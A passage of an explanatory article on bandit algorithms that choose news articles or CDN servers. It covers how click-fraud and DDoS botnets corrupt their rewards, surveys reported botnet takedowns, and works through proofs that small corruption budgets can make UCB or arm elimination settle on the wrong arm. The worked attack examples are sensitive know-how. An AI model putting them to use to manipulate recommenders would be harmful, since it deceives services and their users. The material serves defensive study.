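# Click-fraud botnets and denial-of-service attacks against systems that learn from clicks and server performance

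## How a system learns which article or server to use, and what can corrupt its rewards

Many online services leave routine choices to a program that learns from the results of its earlier choices. A news site may use one to choose its lead article, counting clicks as success. A video service may use one to pick the server that has recently delivered fastest, often in a content-delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of the same content in many places. These programs usually use a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and gets feedback only on the option it picked.

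An attacker can manipulate such a program through its data. The operator of a botnet, a set of infected devices that one person controls remotely, can make the devices click on an article, or request the page repeatedly without clicking. The same devices can send a server so much traffic that it slows down, which is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Fake clicks add false observations to the data, whereas the slow responses of a flooded server are real even though an attacker caused them, so a defence that suits one case can be wrong for the other.

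### The learning loop

An algorithm chooses the lead story on a news page from two articles, A and B. Readers click on A in 5% of its displays and on B in 4%, but nobody at the site knows these rates beforehand. For each visitor, the algorithm picks an article, records 1 for a click or 0 for no click, and updates that article's average. An algorithm can choose between two servers in the same way. Suppose the first answers 95% of requests within the time limit and the second 85%. The algorithm sends each request to one server, records 1 for an answer in time or 0 for a late one, and updates that server's average.

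Each option is called an arm, a term from slot machines, and the recorded number is the reward. The gap, written Δ, is the difference between the mean reward of the best arm and that of another arm. It is 0.01 for the two articles and 0.10 for the two servers. The horizon T is the number of choices, or rounds. Regret is the reward lost over all rounds compared with always picking the best arm. If the site had ten million visitors and showed them all article B, its regret would be 100,000 clicks.

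*Practical Bandits* (2023), an overview of how industry uses these methods, treats a bandit problem in its most general form as learning without full information. The site learns whether a visitor clicked on A, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on B. The algorithm therefore has to explore, which means sometimes picking an arm that does not look best. Suppose the first ten visitors who get A happen not to click, and one early visitor clicks on B. A rule that always picks the article with the higher average will never show A again, so A's average will stay at zero however good the article is.

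A system that chooses between servers can get stuck in the same way. *Learning Adaptive SED for heterogeneous load balancing* (2026) gives a two-server example in which a greedy rule starts with the wrong estimate that the first server is faster. Under light load the queue at that server stays short, so the rule hardly ever uses the second server or gets the measurement that would correct its estimate. When the queue grows long enough for the rule to send a customer to the second server, a single service time corrects the estimate. Forced exploration is therefore worthwhile only where the greedy rule gets too few observations of an arm. Elsewhere in the same experiments, it added regret.

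Exploration can worsen results enough that services limit it. *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) points out that exploring promotes bad items along with good ones, and proposes keeping the existing ranking for the top positions of a search page and using the bandit only for the positions below.

### Rules for choosing

The simplest rule that explores is epsilon-greedy. With K arms, it picks the one with the best record so far with probability 1 − ε, and each of the others with probability ε/(K − 1). *PinDCO* (2026) describes a system that uses this rule to choose among the creatives (alternative designs) for an item. The paper's reasons for exploring are that new creatives arrive in large numbers, the differences between them are subtle, and users' preferences keep shifting. The developers chose epsilon-greedy with serving cost and latency in mind. The rule's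 drawback is that it never stops exploring if ε is fixed. With ε at 0.1 and ten million visitors, the news page shows B about a million times even if the algorithm ranks A first from the start. That loses 10,000 clicks, and the loss doubles if the number of visitors doubles.

The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) takes account of how much data stands behind each average. Around the average of each arm it places an interval that extends up and down by

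w = √(log(2KT/δ) / n),

where n is the number of pulls of that arm, that is, of rounds in which the algorithm picked it, and δ is the failure probability that the designer permits. The expression inside the logarithm is large because the requirement is strict: with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval has to contain the true mean, for all K arms and throughout all T rounds. For two arms, ten million rounds and δ = 0.05, the logarithm comes to about 20.5. The width w is then 0.45 after 100 pulls and 0.045 after 10,000, so a hundred times the data makes the interval ten times narrower.

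In each round, UCB picks the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. Suppose A has had 3 clicks in 100 displays and B has had 20 in 400. B has the higher average, 0.05 compared with 0.03. The upper end is 0.03 + 0.45 = 0.48 for A and 0.05 + 0.23 = 0.28 for B, so UCB shows A to the next visitor. Each further display of A narrows its interval, and UCB switches to B once A's upper end falls below B's. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) calls this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty, meaning that the learner acts as if each arm were as good as the data still allow.

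Active arm elimination uses the same intervals in a different way:

1. Pull all remaining arms in turn, so that each has about the same number of pulls.
2. After each pull, update the average and the width for that arm.
3. If one arm's average exceeds another's by more than the sum of their two widths, drop the lower arm for good.
4. When a single arm is left, pull it for the rest of the horizon.

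When the arms have been pulled equally often, an arm is dropped once the observed gap exceeds 2w. If the observed gap equals the true one, this takes about 820,000 displays of each article. The gap between the two servers is ten times larger, so about 8,200 requests to each are enough. In general, the number of pulls grows with log(T)/Δ². Each pull of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so the regret grows with log(T)/Δ. That comes to about 8,200 lost clicks for the articles or 820 late answers for the servers. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes active arm elimination as an alternative presentation of UCB. Under both rules, the regret grows only logarithmically with the horizon. Both also base most of their decisions on a small early sample, and the proved attacks on them start with that sample.

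Another method, Thompson sampling, dates from 1933 and is very common in practice. For each arm it keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the arm's true mean, draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with little data has a wide distribution, so it is still picked some of the time. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* notes that Thompson sampling generally has slightly weaker guarantees than UCB but often performs better in experiments.

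A contextual bandit uses features of the user or the request when it chooses, unlike the methods so far, which treat all readers alike. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) tests its method on a Microsoft dataset of news reading, where the context is how often a user has visited each news category, the arms are the available articles and the reward is a click. The algorithm learns how rewards depend on features, so a click by one frequent reader of sports pages also changes what similar readers will get. LinUCB, the classic version, assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features. It estimates the weights by regression and, as in UCB, adds a bonus that is large for combinations of features with little data.

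Adversarial algorithms drop the assumption that rewards follow a fixed distribution. The best known is EXP3, which gives each arm an initial weight of 1. It picks an arm at random, mostly in proportion to the weights, with a small share γ of the probability spread evenly over all arms. It then divides the observed reward by the probability with which it picked that arm, so that arms do not fall behind merely because they are seldom picked, and multiplies the arm's weight by an exponential of the result. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, give an upper bound on its regret of order √(KT log K) for any reward sequence fixed before the first round. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, describe the loss of performance that comes with this protection as heavy. If the horizon grows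 a hundredfold, a bound of that form grows tenfold, while the logarithm in the example above grows by just over a fifth.

### Where such learners run

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) says that researchers identified contextual bandits early on as a promising fit for the dynamics of news, and cites work for the Yahoo! News website. LinUCB comes from that line of work. Li, Chu, Langford and Schapire published it in 2010 in *A contextual-bandit approach to personalized news article recommendation*.

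*Enhancing Prediction Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Radziszewski and Ociepka, 2024) describes Aureus, the recommender at Onet.pl, a Polish news site with about six million unique users a month. Aureus handles over a thousand requests a second. The publisher first built it to automate the editors' curation of the news feed, and after offline and online trials the developers settled on UCB and Thompson sampling as the most effective bandit rules. In a live test on the recommendations below articles, random selection scored 35.2% lower than Thompson sampling on the publisher's business measure. Dividing readers into segments with similar tastes and running a separate bandit in each raised the score by 21.6%, and the best mixture of segmented bandits with other models raised it by 43.9%. These figures come from a selected sample of users and one part of the page, so they do not carry over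 directly to the homepage, where Aureus also runs. Segmentation also affects security because each bandit learns from fewer readers, so the same number of fake clicks would have more influence if the bots could get themselves sorted into one segment.

Public broadcasters have also taken up these methods. Slides by Grün (2023) of the German broadcaster ZDF present a bandit as the way to automate a "Newly available" row that staff had curated by hand. In March 2025, an event on bandits for recommenders at the broadcasters NRK, VRT and ZDF included talks by Degryse (2025), *Multi-armed bandits for recommender optimization*, and Kiltz (2025), *Contextual multi-armed bandits*.

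*Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes a contextual bandit deployed in an online shop. The bandit selects and ranks the top seven recommendation modules on a page and keeps learning as customers click. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a live experiment on a small percentage of a video platform's users. Thompson sampling chose among a handful of candidate thumbnails for each video, while a control group saw a default frame from the middle of the video.

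Most documented systems that learn which server to use are prototypes. Choosing a CDN by measured quality is an established topic in the industry. *Multi-CDN Streaming* (Reznik, 2025), a talk from the video company Brightcove, lists optimisation by quality of service alongside traffic distribution and cost commitments. A prototype from a hackathon of the IETF (2025), the body that sets internet standards, tracks throughput, round-trip time and stalls for every CDN inside the video player, and can switch by highest throughput, lowest round-trip time or a learned strategy. *Adaptive CDN Node Selection in Dynamic ICT Systems Using Online Controlled Experiments* (Zanichkovskyy, Fast and Masyuk, 2025) explicitly treats the choice of CDN node as a bandit problem in which the goal is to reduce average latency. *Pytheas* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) did the same for video quality, using groups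 of similar sessions. *Learning Production-Optimized Congestion Control Selection for Alibaba Cloud CDN* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than a year of production use for a related system, which does not pick the server but learns from the network it serves which congestion-control method (the rule that sets how fast a server sends data) suits which network conditions.

The slot-machine analogy also fits servers less well than articles, because a server or network path slows down as traffic moves onto it, while an article doesn't become duller when the site shows it more often. *2SYN* (2025), which applies epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling to the choice between network paths, names this slowdown as a limitation of the whole approach. The learner's own choices therefore distort some of its measurements even without an attacker.

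### Rewards that an attacker has changed

Lykouris and colleagues introduced the standard model of attacks on these rewards. It falls between the two assumptions above, fixed distributions and arbitrary rewards, because most of the data follow a stable random pattern and an adversary changes the rest. Each round has four steps.

1. The algorithm sets the probability with which it will pick each arm.
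2. Nature draws an original reward for every arm from that arm's fixed distribution.
3. The adversary, who knows the probabilities, the original rewards and everything that happened in earlier rounds, replaces the original rewards with altered ones between 0 and 1.
4. The algorithm draws its arm and observes the altered reward of that arm only.

The corruption budget C adds up the largest change in each round:

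C = Σₜ maxₐ |altered rewardₜ(a) − original rewardₜ(a)|.

A round adds 1 to the total corruption if the adversary changes a reward from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, whether for one arm or all of them, and adds nothing if the adversary doesn't interfere.

Lykouris and colleagues first apply the model to click fraud in advertising, where botnets simulate users to trick the learning algorithm. In their example, a bot keeps running searches that trigger a certain ad but never clicks on it. The ad then seems to have a very low click-through rate (the share of its displays that users click on), and a competitor's ad gains. The paper is theoretical and uses this example as motivation. It does not measure how often anyone does this.

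C measures how much the bots change the reward data, not how many requests they make. A bot's visit can be modeled as a reader's visit whose outcome the bot has overwritten. Suppose bots interfere only with article A, whose true click-through rate is 5%, and do so in 1,000 rounds. If they always click, they change about 950 zeros into ones, so C is about 950. If they always withhold the click, about 950 of the outcomes would have been zero anyway, so C is only about 50. A botnet may therefore need many more visits to add one unit to C by withholding clicks than by clicking.

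The adversary commits to the altered rewards before the algorithm draws its arm, so changing the reward for article A uses up budget even in a round where the page shows B. Yang and colleagues study a stronger attacker, who sees the chosen arm first and uses budget only on that arm. A real bot is in that position because it loads the page before it clicks. A guarantee for a given C against the first adversary can therefore cover less bot activity than a reader would expect from the value of C.

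Regret can be calculated from the altered rewards, as in the main definition of Lykouris and colleagues, or from the original ones, which they treat as an extension for cases such as spam. They say the difference in performance between the two is at most C, the adversary's total change, because the algorithm's total reward cannot shift by more than that. But regret compares the algorithm's total with the best arm's, and each can shift by C, so the two versions of regret can differ by up to 2C. Gupta and colleagues accordingly write the difference as O(C), meaning at most a constant multiple of C.

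Whether regret is measured on altered or original rewards hardly matters when C is small, but the choice can make a good result meaningless when C is large. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and in each round the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability one half. Neither arm is then better on average in the altered rewards the algorithm receives, and EXP3 easily meets its √T guarantee. But if regret is measured on the original rewards, an algorithm that splits its picks evenly loses T/2, half the available reward. Gupta and colleagues argue that the altered rewards are the wrong measure for click fraud and fake reviews, because rewards that came from the corruption have no value to the service. A news site, for example, gains nothing from bot clicks and wants to find the article that people read.

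A DDoS attack on a server changes the real reward. If the attack makes the server miss its time limit, the user has really waited, and the altered reward is the one the service actually earned. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who floods a network path with dummy packets to raise its latency, and they distinguish this from an attack that changes only what the learner observes. Lykouris and colleagues include both kinds in one definition. In their example, a restaurant's rating may drop because competitors post fake reviews, or because construction next door makes it temporarily less pleasant. The formula for C counts both equally, even though someone choosing a restaurant tonight would do best to ignore the fake reviews but has good reason to avoid the construction.

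## Where botnet traffic enters the data, and what botnets have been observed to do

A botnet can affect what a learning system records at five points, and only some of the resulting records are false.

| Entry point | What the system records | Is the record true? | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clicks | A click (reward 1) on the displayed article | No. A bot clicked, not a reader | Devices that can load the public page and pass as readers |
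| Withheld clicks | A display without a click (reward 0) | No. No reader saw the article | The same devices, and a site that counts their visits as displays |
| False reports | A delay, stall or speed for a server | No. The client invented it | Control of clients whose measurements the service accepts |
| Flooding a server | Late or failed responses from that server | Yes. Users really waited | Enough traffic to overload the server or the link to it |
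| Overloading the logging path | Nothing, or 0 if the system treats a missing record as a failure | The loss is real, but a 0 in its place can be false | Enough traffic to overload the machines that collect clicks or measurements |

None of these attacks requires a break-in. A bot can fake a click by loading a public page and behaving enough like a reader for the site to count the click. Withholding clicks works only if the site counts the bot's visit as a display. Many sites count displays with a script that runs in the visitor's browser, so a program that downloads the page without running scripts doesn't change their data.

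False reports are possible when a user's own device takes the measurements, as in the IETF's hackathon prototype. If each video player learns only from its own measurements, a false figure affects only that player. Designs like Pytheas group similar sessions, so an attacker who controls some clients in a group can influence what the system chooses for the others.

An attacker who floods a server doesn't need any contact with the learning system and may not know it exists. A gang that floods a server to extort money from its owner changes the system's data as much as a rival does when trying to divert the server's traffic.

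Lost feedback does the most damage when it affects some arms more than others. Suppose an overloaded logging server loses 30% of all clicks on the two articles with click-through rates of 5% and 4%, but still counts every display. The apparent rates fall to 3.5% and 2.8%. Article A still has the higher rate, but the gap Δ shrinks from 0.01 to 0.007. Since the number of displays needed to tell the articles apart grows with 1/Δ², the algorithm needs about twice as many. If the site showed A only during the overload and B only afterwards, A's apparent rate would be 3.5% against B's 4%, and the algorithm would select the wrong article.

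### Ad fraud on infected streaming boxes

Much of the field evidence on fake clicks comes from investigations of advertising fraud. Several of the largest operations exposed in 2025 and 2026 ran on cheap TV streaming boxes. In March 2025 the security company HUMAN, working with Google, Trend Micro and others, disclosed one called BADBOX 2.0. It infected off-brand devices that run the Android Open Source Project, the free base version of Android, without Google's security certification. HUMAN Security's *HUMAN Exposes BADBOX 2.0 Scheme Infecting 1 Million Off-Brand Android Open Source* (2025) reported more than one million infected devices, compared with 74,000 for the original BADBOX of 2023. Four months later, Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) announced a lawsuit against the operators and reported more than ten million infected devices. The difference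 may reflect later discoveries or another way of counting.

The operators of BADBOX 2.0 earned money in several ways. Preinstalled apps loaded ads that the device's owner could not see, and hidden browser windows visited gaming websites full of ads. The operators ran nearly 1,000 of these sites to collect the proceeds. HUMAN Security also describes infected devices visiting low-quality websites and clicking on ads there. These fake clicks used up advertisers' budgets, but they were on ads, not news articles.

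BADBOX 3.0, which HUMAN Security disclosed on 18 November 2026, made money from ad views that were hidden or invented. Its size is usually measured in bid requests, which are messages that offer an advertising slot to buyers in an automated auction. *HUMAN Disrupts BADBOX 3.0, an Ad Fraud Operation Running Inside Cheap Consumer* (2026) reports roughly 40 billion of these a day at the peak. That was more than 4% of the connected-TV traffic that HUMAN observed, according to Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026). The infected TV boxes played video ads in an invisible window, while the bid requests were disguised as coming from well-known streaming apps. Mediasat's *Infected Chinese TV boxes ran the largest ad fraud scheme ever disclosed* (2026) also describes requests in which the fraudsters claimed that a server had inserted an ad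 into a stream, when there was no viewer or device. The scheme, as HUMAN described it, did not involve clicks on articles.

HUMAN did not say how many devices BADBOX 3.0 had infected, and two other figures are easy to mistake for a device count. One software repository that supplied the malware received 367,023 download requests in a month, but a single box can make many requests, and the repository was one of several sources. The operators also rented out the boxes' internet connections through their own proxy network. Infobae's *Cajas de TV Android baratas e infectadas generaron 40.000 millones de solicitudes* (2026) reports that they advertised about 200,000 nodes, while HUMAN measured peaks of about 340,000 unique connections.

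The 40 billion figure is also a poor guide to the money involved, because most bid requests never lead to a sale. In Digiday's *The Rundown*, Shailin Dhar, a partner at the auditing firm Futureproof TMT, says that buyers fill about 2% of the connected-TV slots his firm audits and that the rate for fraudulent slots could be considerably lower. At a fill rate of 0.5% and a price of $3 per thousand views, 40 billion requests would bring in about $600,000 a day. Dhar stressed that this is an illustration, not an estimate of what the operators earned. Others Digiday asked thought advertisers might have lost millions of dollars a day at the peak. HUMAN gave no loss figure. It has a commercial reason to lead with the largest available number, because it sells protection against ad fraud and its announcement lists the products that cover BADBOX 3.0.

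In the same month, Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* described more than 1.3 million set-top boxes with a backdoor. Google assessed with high confidence that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had built it in on purpose. Videostrong then sold access to criminal groups, which loaded their own modules onto the boxes. Rijo (2026), in *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes*, identifies two kinds of ad fraud among these modules. Some code reported views of ads that the box had never shown. A separate application opened hidden browser windows and scrolled, clicked, typed and played media in them. Google's report does not name an advertiser or ad network that paid for the traffic, and Rijo found no response from Videostrong in it.

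Google also took down the command servers of the groups that had bought access. It estimates that this cut off at least ten million more devices, which those groups had infected through other channels. Google has an interest in how this account is received because it sells advertising, certifies Android devices, and had to explain how Videostrong got the malicious code past its tests. Its admission that the tests had a gap makes the account somewhat more credible, since a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own. The device counts should not be added together, because Mediasat reports that some XCPE command domains also served BADBOX 3.0, so the same box may appear in more than one total.

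The most elaborate fake clicks in the recent evidence came from a different set of devices, H96 streaming sticks. In July 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) described findings by the security company Bitsight that the sticks posed as mobile phones and clicked on ads on AI-generated websites. These sites, too, existed for the fraud. The group behind the scheme combined several vision and reasoning systems so that the bots could recognise ads and move around a site much as a person would. A filter that looks for crude, repetitive behaviour would have trouble detecting such bots.

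These frauds can still affect a learning system by accident, and the direction of the error depends on what the system counts as a reward. Suppose an advertising platform uses a bandit algorithm to choose which ad to show, and a hidden window on an infected box plays the chosen ad to the end. If the reward is a click, the platform records a display without one, which has the same effect as a withheld click and makes the ad look worse. If the reward is a completed view, the platform records a success and the ad looks better.

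Takedown reports do not contain enough information to determine the size of that effect. HUMAN and Google count devices, bid requests and connections, but the effect on a learner depends on how many bot records remain after the service filters its data and how those records are spread over the arms. If bots add the same number of false clicks to every article, the ranking may stay the same, whereas a much smaller number on one article could change it. Only the service that runs the algorithm has the logs needed to work this out. Estimating corruption from the size of a botnet therefore requires a separate calculation with its own assumptions.

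Takedown reports are also a poor guide to bought engagement, such as paid streams of a song, fake trending topics or click farms that promote a product in an online shop. Customers buy such engagement to change what a platform recommends, which is much closer to the attack in the theory than ad fraud is. Investigators of ad fraud follow advertisers' money, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how common bought engagement is. The findings do show that suitable tools exist. Software that scrolls, clicks and plays media in a hidden browser could do the same on a news page or a music service, though the XCPE findings concern its use for ad fraud.

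### Floods: a few giants and millions of short attacks

The best-known botnet behind recent DDoS attacks is Aisuru. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimate that it had between one and four million infected hosts, and say that distributors rented out parts of it for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The Hacker News reported that the closely related Kimwolf botnet had taken over more than two million Android devices, most of them off-brand televisions. Most of these figures come from Cloudflare, which runs a large CDN and sells DDoS protection. Its reports count the attacks it blocked on its own network and argue for the automatic, always-on protection it offers.

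The largest of these attacks reached 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) per second and lasted 35 seconds. Press accounts disagree about its date. Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* dates it to 19 December 2025, as part of a campaign that Cloudflare named "The Night Before Christmas", while Paganini (2026), in *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*, dates it to a month earlier. Cloudflare's *2025 q4 ddos threat report* supports November, because it places the December campaign "just weeks after" the record. The Hacker News also reports that the campaign's attacks reached at most 24 terabits per second, which is further evidence that the record attack was not part of it.

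In March 2026 the US Justice Department and its partners disrupted Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected millions of video recorders, web cameras, routers and similar devices. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* cites court documents that count more than 200,000 attack commands for Aisuru, 90,000 for JackSkid, 25,000 for Kimwolf and 1,000 for Mossad. The operators sold access to other people, and extortion was at least one motive, since some attackers demanded money from their victims. These claims also come from an interested source, the authorities that brought the case.

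Two Cloudflare reports cover later developments, one from January to June 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026) and the other from July to September (Cloudflare, 2026). Both distinguish network-layer attacks, which fill a connection with traffic or exhaust network equipment, from HTTP attacks, which send a web server large numbers of page requests.

| | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
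| Network-layer attacks blocked | 23.2 million | 18.2 million |
| Share that ended in under 10 minutes | 90.60% | 96% |
| Share below a given size | 96.62% under 500 megabits per second | 98% under 1 gigabit per second |
| Attacks above 1 terabit per second | 935 | 251 |
| HTTP attack requests blocked | 29.64 trillion | 14.4 trillion |
| Media and publishing | Most attacked industry, with 14.2% of HTTP attack requests | Most attacked industry, at roughly a quarter of its April-to-June share |

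Cloudflare used a different size limit in each report, 500 megabits per second in one and 1 gigabit per second in the other. Both figures are correct for their period, though they can seem contradictory when press accounts quote them separately. Small attacks can still do harm. Cloudflare considers 100 megabits per second enough to overwhelm a server or website.

Cloudflare counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, 38% more than the 13.2 million of the previous quarter and 208% more than the 5.9 million that Yoachimik and Pacheco counted in the third quarter of 2025. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) applies the 208% to short and small attacks only, as does the opening summary of Cloudflare's report. Further down, the report gives 208% as the year-on-year rise in all network-layer attacks, which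 the counts support.

Cloudflare links the fall in attacks above one terabit per second to the police action against the four botnets, but the timing makes that link uncertain. Cloudflare blocked about 130 such attacks from January to March 2026. The number rose sixfold to 805 from April to June, the three months after the takedown, then fell to 251 from July to September. The takedown may have had a delayed effect, but other causes could explain the pattern equally well, and Cloudflare says new variants of the botnets keep appearing.

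For a system that learns which server to use, the length of an attack matters as well as its size. Most of these attacks ended within ten minutes, although one in August 2026 lasted 49.7 hours. Cloudflare says the effects of even a short attack, such as unstable routing and application timeouts, can take hours or days to resolve, but it doesn't report how often that happens. Its totals also count blocked attacks. If Cloudflare stops the traffic before it reaches the server, the server stays fast and the learner records nothing unusual. The third-quarter total of 18.2 million therefore measures attempted attacks, and the number of servers that slowed down could be far lower.

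Media and publishing received 14.2% of HTTP attack requests in the first half of 2026, or about 4.2 trillion requests, nearly four times as many as the next industry. Cloudflare attributes this to coverage of Iran, Ukraine and the World Cup. If the share from April to June was close to the half-year figure, the third-quarter share was about 3.5%. An HTTP flood can also get into a news site's click data if the site records a display whenever its server sends a page. Each attack request that gets through would then count as a display without a click, and most of these displays would be of the article that the algorithm already favoured. This is an inference from how such logging works. A site that counts displays with a script in the browser would be much less exposed.

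It is hard to infer an attacker's motive from attack statistics. In Cloudflare's tables, a flood meant to make a learning system switch to another server would look the same as one launched by extortionists or political groups, so the tables cannot show whether anyone has flooded a server for that purpose.

### The same devices, rented out to different customers

Ad fraud and DDoS attacks often use the same devices, and residential proxy networks are one link between them. These networks sell access to ordinary people's internet connections. A customer's traffic passes through the proxy company's servers and then through a device in someone's home, so it reaches the website from the home's IP address. The customer doesn't have to infect any devices, because the network's operator has already put the proxy software on them.

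On 2 July 2026, Google, the FBI and other partners acted against one of the largest of these networks, NetNut, which researchers also call Popa. Google (2026) estimates that it had at least two million devices, but warns that such networks are extremely hard to measure. In one week of June, Google observed 316 distinct groups of malicious activity using suspected NetNut connections, including criminals and spies. These groups used the connections to hide where their traffic came from and to try common passwords on large numbers of accounts. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) also lists advertising fraud and cites Google's report for it, but the report doesn't mention it among the activities of the 316 groups. NetNut is therefore good evidence of large-scale proxy access, but weaker evidence of fake clicks. As with XCPE, Google counted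 the devices and also took part in the takedown whose success it reports.

NetNut has several links to other botnets. Google found NetNut components designed for BADBOX 2.0, and Videostrong's customers loaded a NetNut module, among other software, onto XCPE boxes. Researchers at several companies have also documented attackers using NetNut to infect devices with variants of Mirai, malware used mainly for DDoS attacks. Kimwolf grew in a similar way, often by reaching devices through proxy networks such as IPIDEA, which Google disrupted in January 2026. HUMAN says that people who bought proxy access to BADBOX 2.0 devices used it for DDoS attacks, while the operators earned money from ads on the same devices. Bitsight found that an H96 stick relayed proxy traffic or committed ad fraud, but never both at once.

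This combination of businesses is older than streaming boxes. *Explaining botnet* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that three men pleaded guilty in 2017 over the original Mirai botnet, and that two of them also admitted infecting more than 100,000 devices for another botnet, which they used mainly for advertising and click fraud. A botnet operator can sell the use of an infected device's connection and address to any paying customer.

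Home IP addresses are valuable to these customers because they make it harder to block traffic by address, one of the simplest defences. Companies publish lists of the addresses that belong to data centres, and a site can discard clicks from them because few readers browse from a data centre. An infected box in a living room has the same kind of address as a real reader. The operators of Methbot, whom US prosecutors indicted in 2018, ran their bots on more than 1,900 rented servers but registered over 650,000 addresses so that they would look residential. Proxy networks instead offer addresses in real homes. According to Rijo, access to BADBOX 2.0 devices costs $13.64 for five gigabytes of traffic.

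A network with millions of addresses also weakens limits on how often one address may click, because no device stands out if each makes only a handful of clicks. In the BADBOX 3.0 traffic, about 40% of the requests supposedly from one popular app arrived through residential proxies. Among requests from the United States, the share was 80%.

Blocking by address can still help. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that nearly 70% of the HTTP attacks in the third quarter of 2025 came from botnets that Cloudflare already knew, so a company that sees a large part of the internet's traffic can recognise many attackers from earlier attacks. Home addresses also did not hide a revealing pattern in BADBOX 3.0's traffic. A few models of cheap Android device sent nearly all of the requests to one family of apps, whereas ordinary connected-TV devices spread theirs across many. HUMAN claims more generally that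 residential proxies do not conceal malicious behaviour from its detection systems, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and HUMAN's announcement includes no test of it.

Takedowns have had limited success so far. After the action against IPIDEA, Google observed that proxy operators with shrunken networks were buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* quotes a similar warning from Google that operators who lose one component quickly switch to a rival's. Dhar told Digiday there was roughly a 90% chance that at least one other operation comparable to BADBOX 3.0 was running undetected. That is one person's guess, but a service would be unwise to assume that a takedown ends its exposure.

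Botnets harm several groups. Advertisers pay for views that nobody had, and the makers of legitimate streaming apps find their names on fraudulent requests. Some victims of the four botnets' DDoS attacks reported tens of thousands of dollars in losses and repair costs. Aisuru sent so much traffic through the internet providers of infected homes that it also disrupted parts of the US internet that nobody had targeted. The owners of infected devices pay for the bandwidth, and strangers who use their connection may be able to reach other devices on the home network.

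Services that defend themselves against botnet traffic can further harm the owners of the devices that send it. Google warns that internet providers may flag or block the legitimate traffic of people whose devices belong to a proxy network. A news site does similar harm on a smaller scale when it discards every click from a suspicious home IP address, including the residents' real clicks.

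## Proofs that a few altered rewards can mislead standard algorithms

Reports on botnets give the number of devices and requests, but the harm to a learning system depends on how much altered data it takes to make its algorithm settle on the wrong arm. For standard algorithms, that amount can be very small. The proofs assume attackers have more control over the data than most botnets do, and some of the conclusions depend on that control.

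### Losing the best arm early

Lykouris and colleagues explain that active arm elimination and UCB are vulnerable because they rely on a small early sample. An adversary who corrupts the first O(log T) steps can make active arm elimination drop the best arm. The algorithm never pulls a dropped arm again, so later uncorrupted rewards cannot correct the mistake.

Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm B a mean of 0.5, with T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01. The logarithm in the interval width, log(2KT/δ), is about 19.8. After n pulls of each arm, the algorithm drops the lower one if the two averages differ by more than 2√(19.8/n). On clean data the averages differ by about 0.1, so the algorithm drops B after about 7,900 pulls of each arm, having lost about 790 in reward.

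If an adversary sets every reward from A to 0, B's average stays near 0.5, and the algorithm drops A once 0.5 exceeds 2√(19.8/n), which happens after about 317 pulls of each arm. If the rewards are zeros and ones, about 60% of A's 317 rewards would have been ones, so the expected corruption is about 190. The algorithm then pulls B for the rest of the million rounds and loses 0.1 each time. The total loss is close to 100,000, more than 500 times the corruption.

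UCB never drops an arm for good, but with the same intervals it takes even less corruption to mislead. If every pull of A returns 0, the upper end of A's interval is √(19.8/n), which falls below 0.5 after 80 pulls. B's upper end stays at 0.5 or higher as long as its interval contains its true mean, so UCB stops picking A after a total corruption of about 48. Some versions of UCB slowly widen their intervals as the rounds pass, so they return to A now and then, and the adversary has to corrupt A's reward each time.

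Low click-through rates give a news site some protection. With the two articles from the earlier example, at 5% and 4%, and ten million visitors, an adversary must delete all of A's clicks for about 51,000 displays, because A's average starts close to zero and cannot fall far. The adversary deletes about 2,600 clicks, and the site loses about 99,000. The ratio of lost to deleted clicks is much lower than in the first example, but still close to 40 to 1.

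Better design cannot remove the problem entirely. Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data has regret at least proportional to C in some cases. Such an algorithm can pull the worse arm only about log(T)/Δ² times, so it must go through long stretches of hardly testing that arm. An adversary who makes the best arm look like the worse one just before such a stretch leaves the algorithm with almost no data that could reveal the error. The obvious fix is to widen the confidence intervals, but this slows learning.

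### An attacker who rewrites one reward at a time

Lykouris and colleagues ask how much damage a limited adversary can do. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) ask how small the total change to the rewards can be for an attacker to take control of the algorithm. In each round, the algorithm picks an arm and the world produces a reward. The attacker sees both and may subtract any amount from the reward before it reaches the algorithm. The attacker wants the algorithm to pick a target arm in all but o(T) of T rounds, where o(T) is a quantity that grows more slowly than T.

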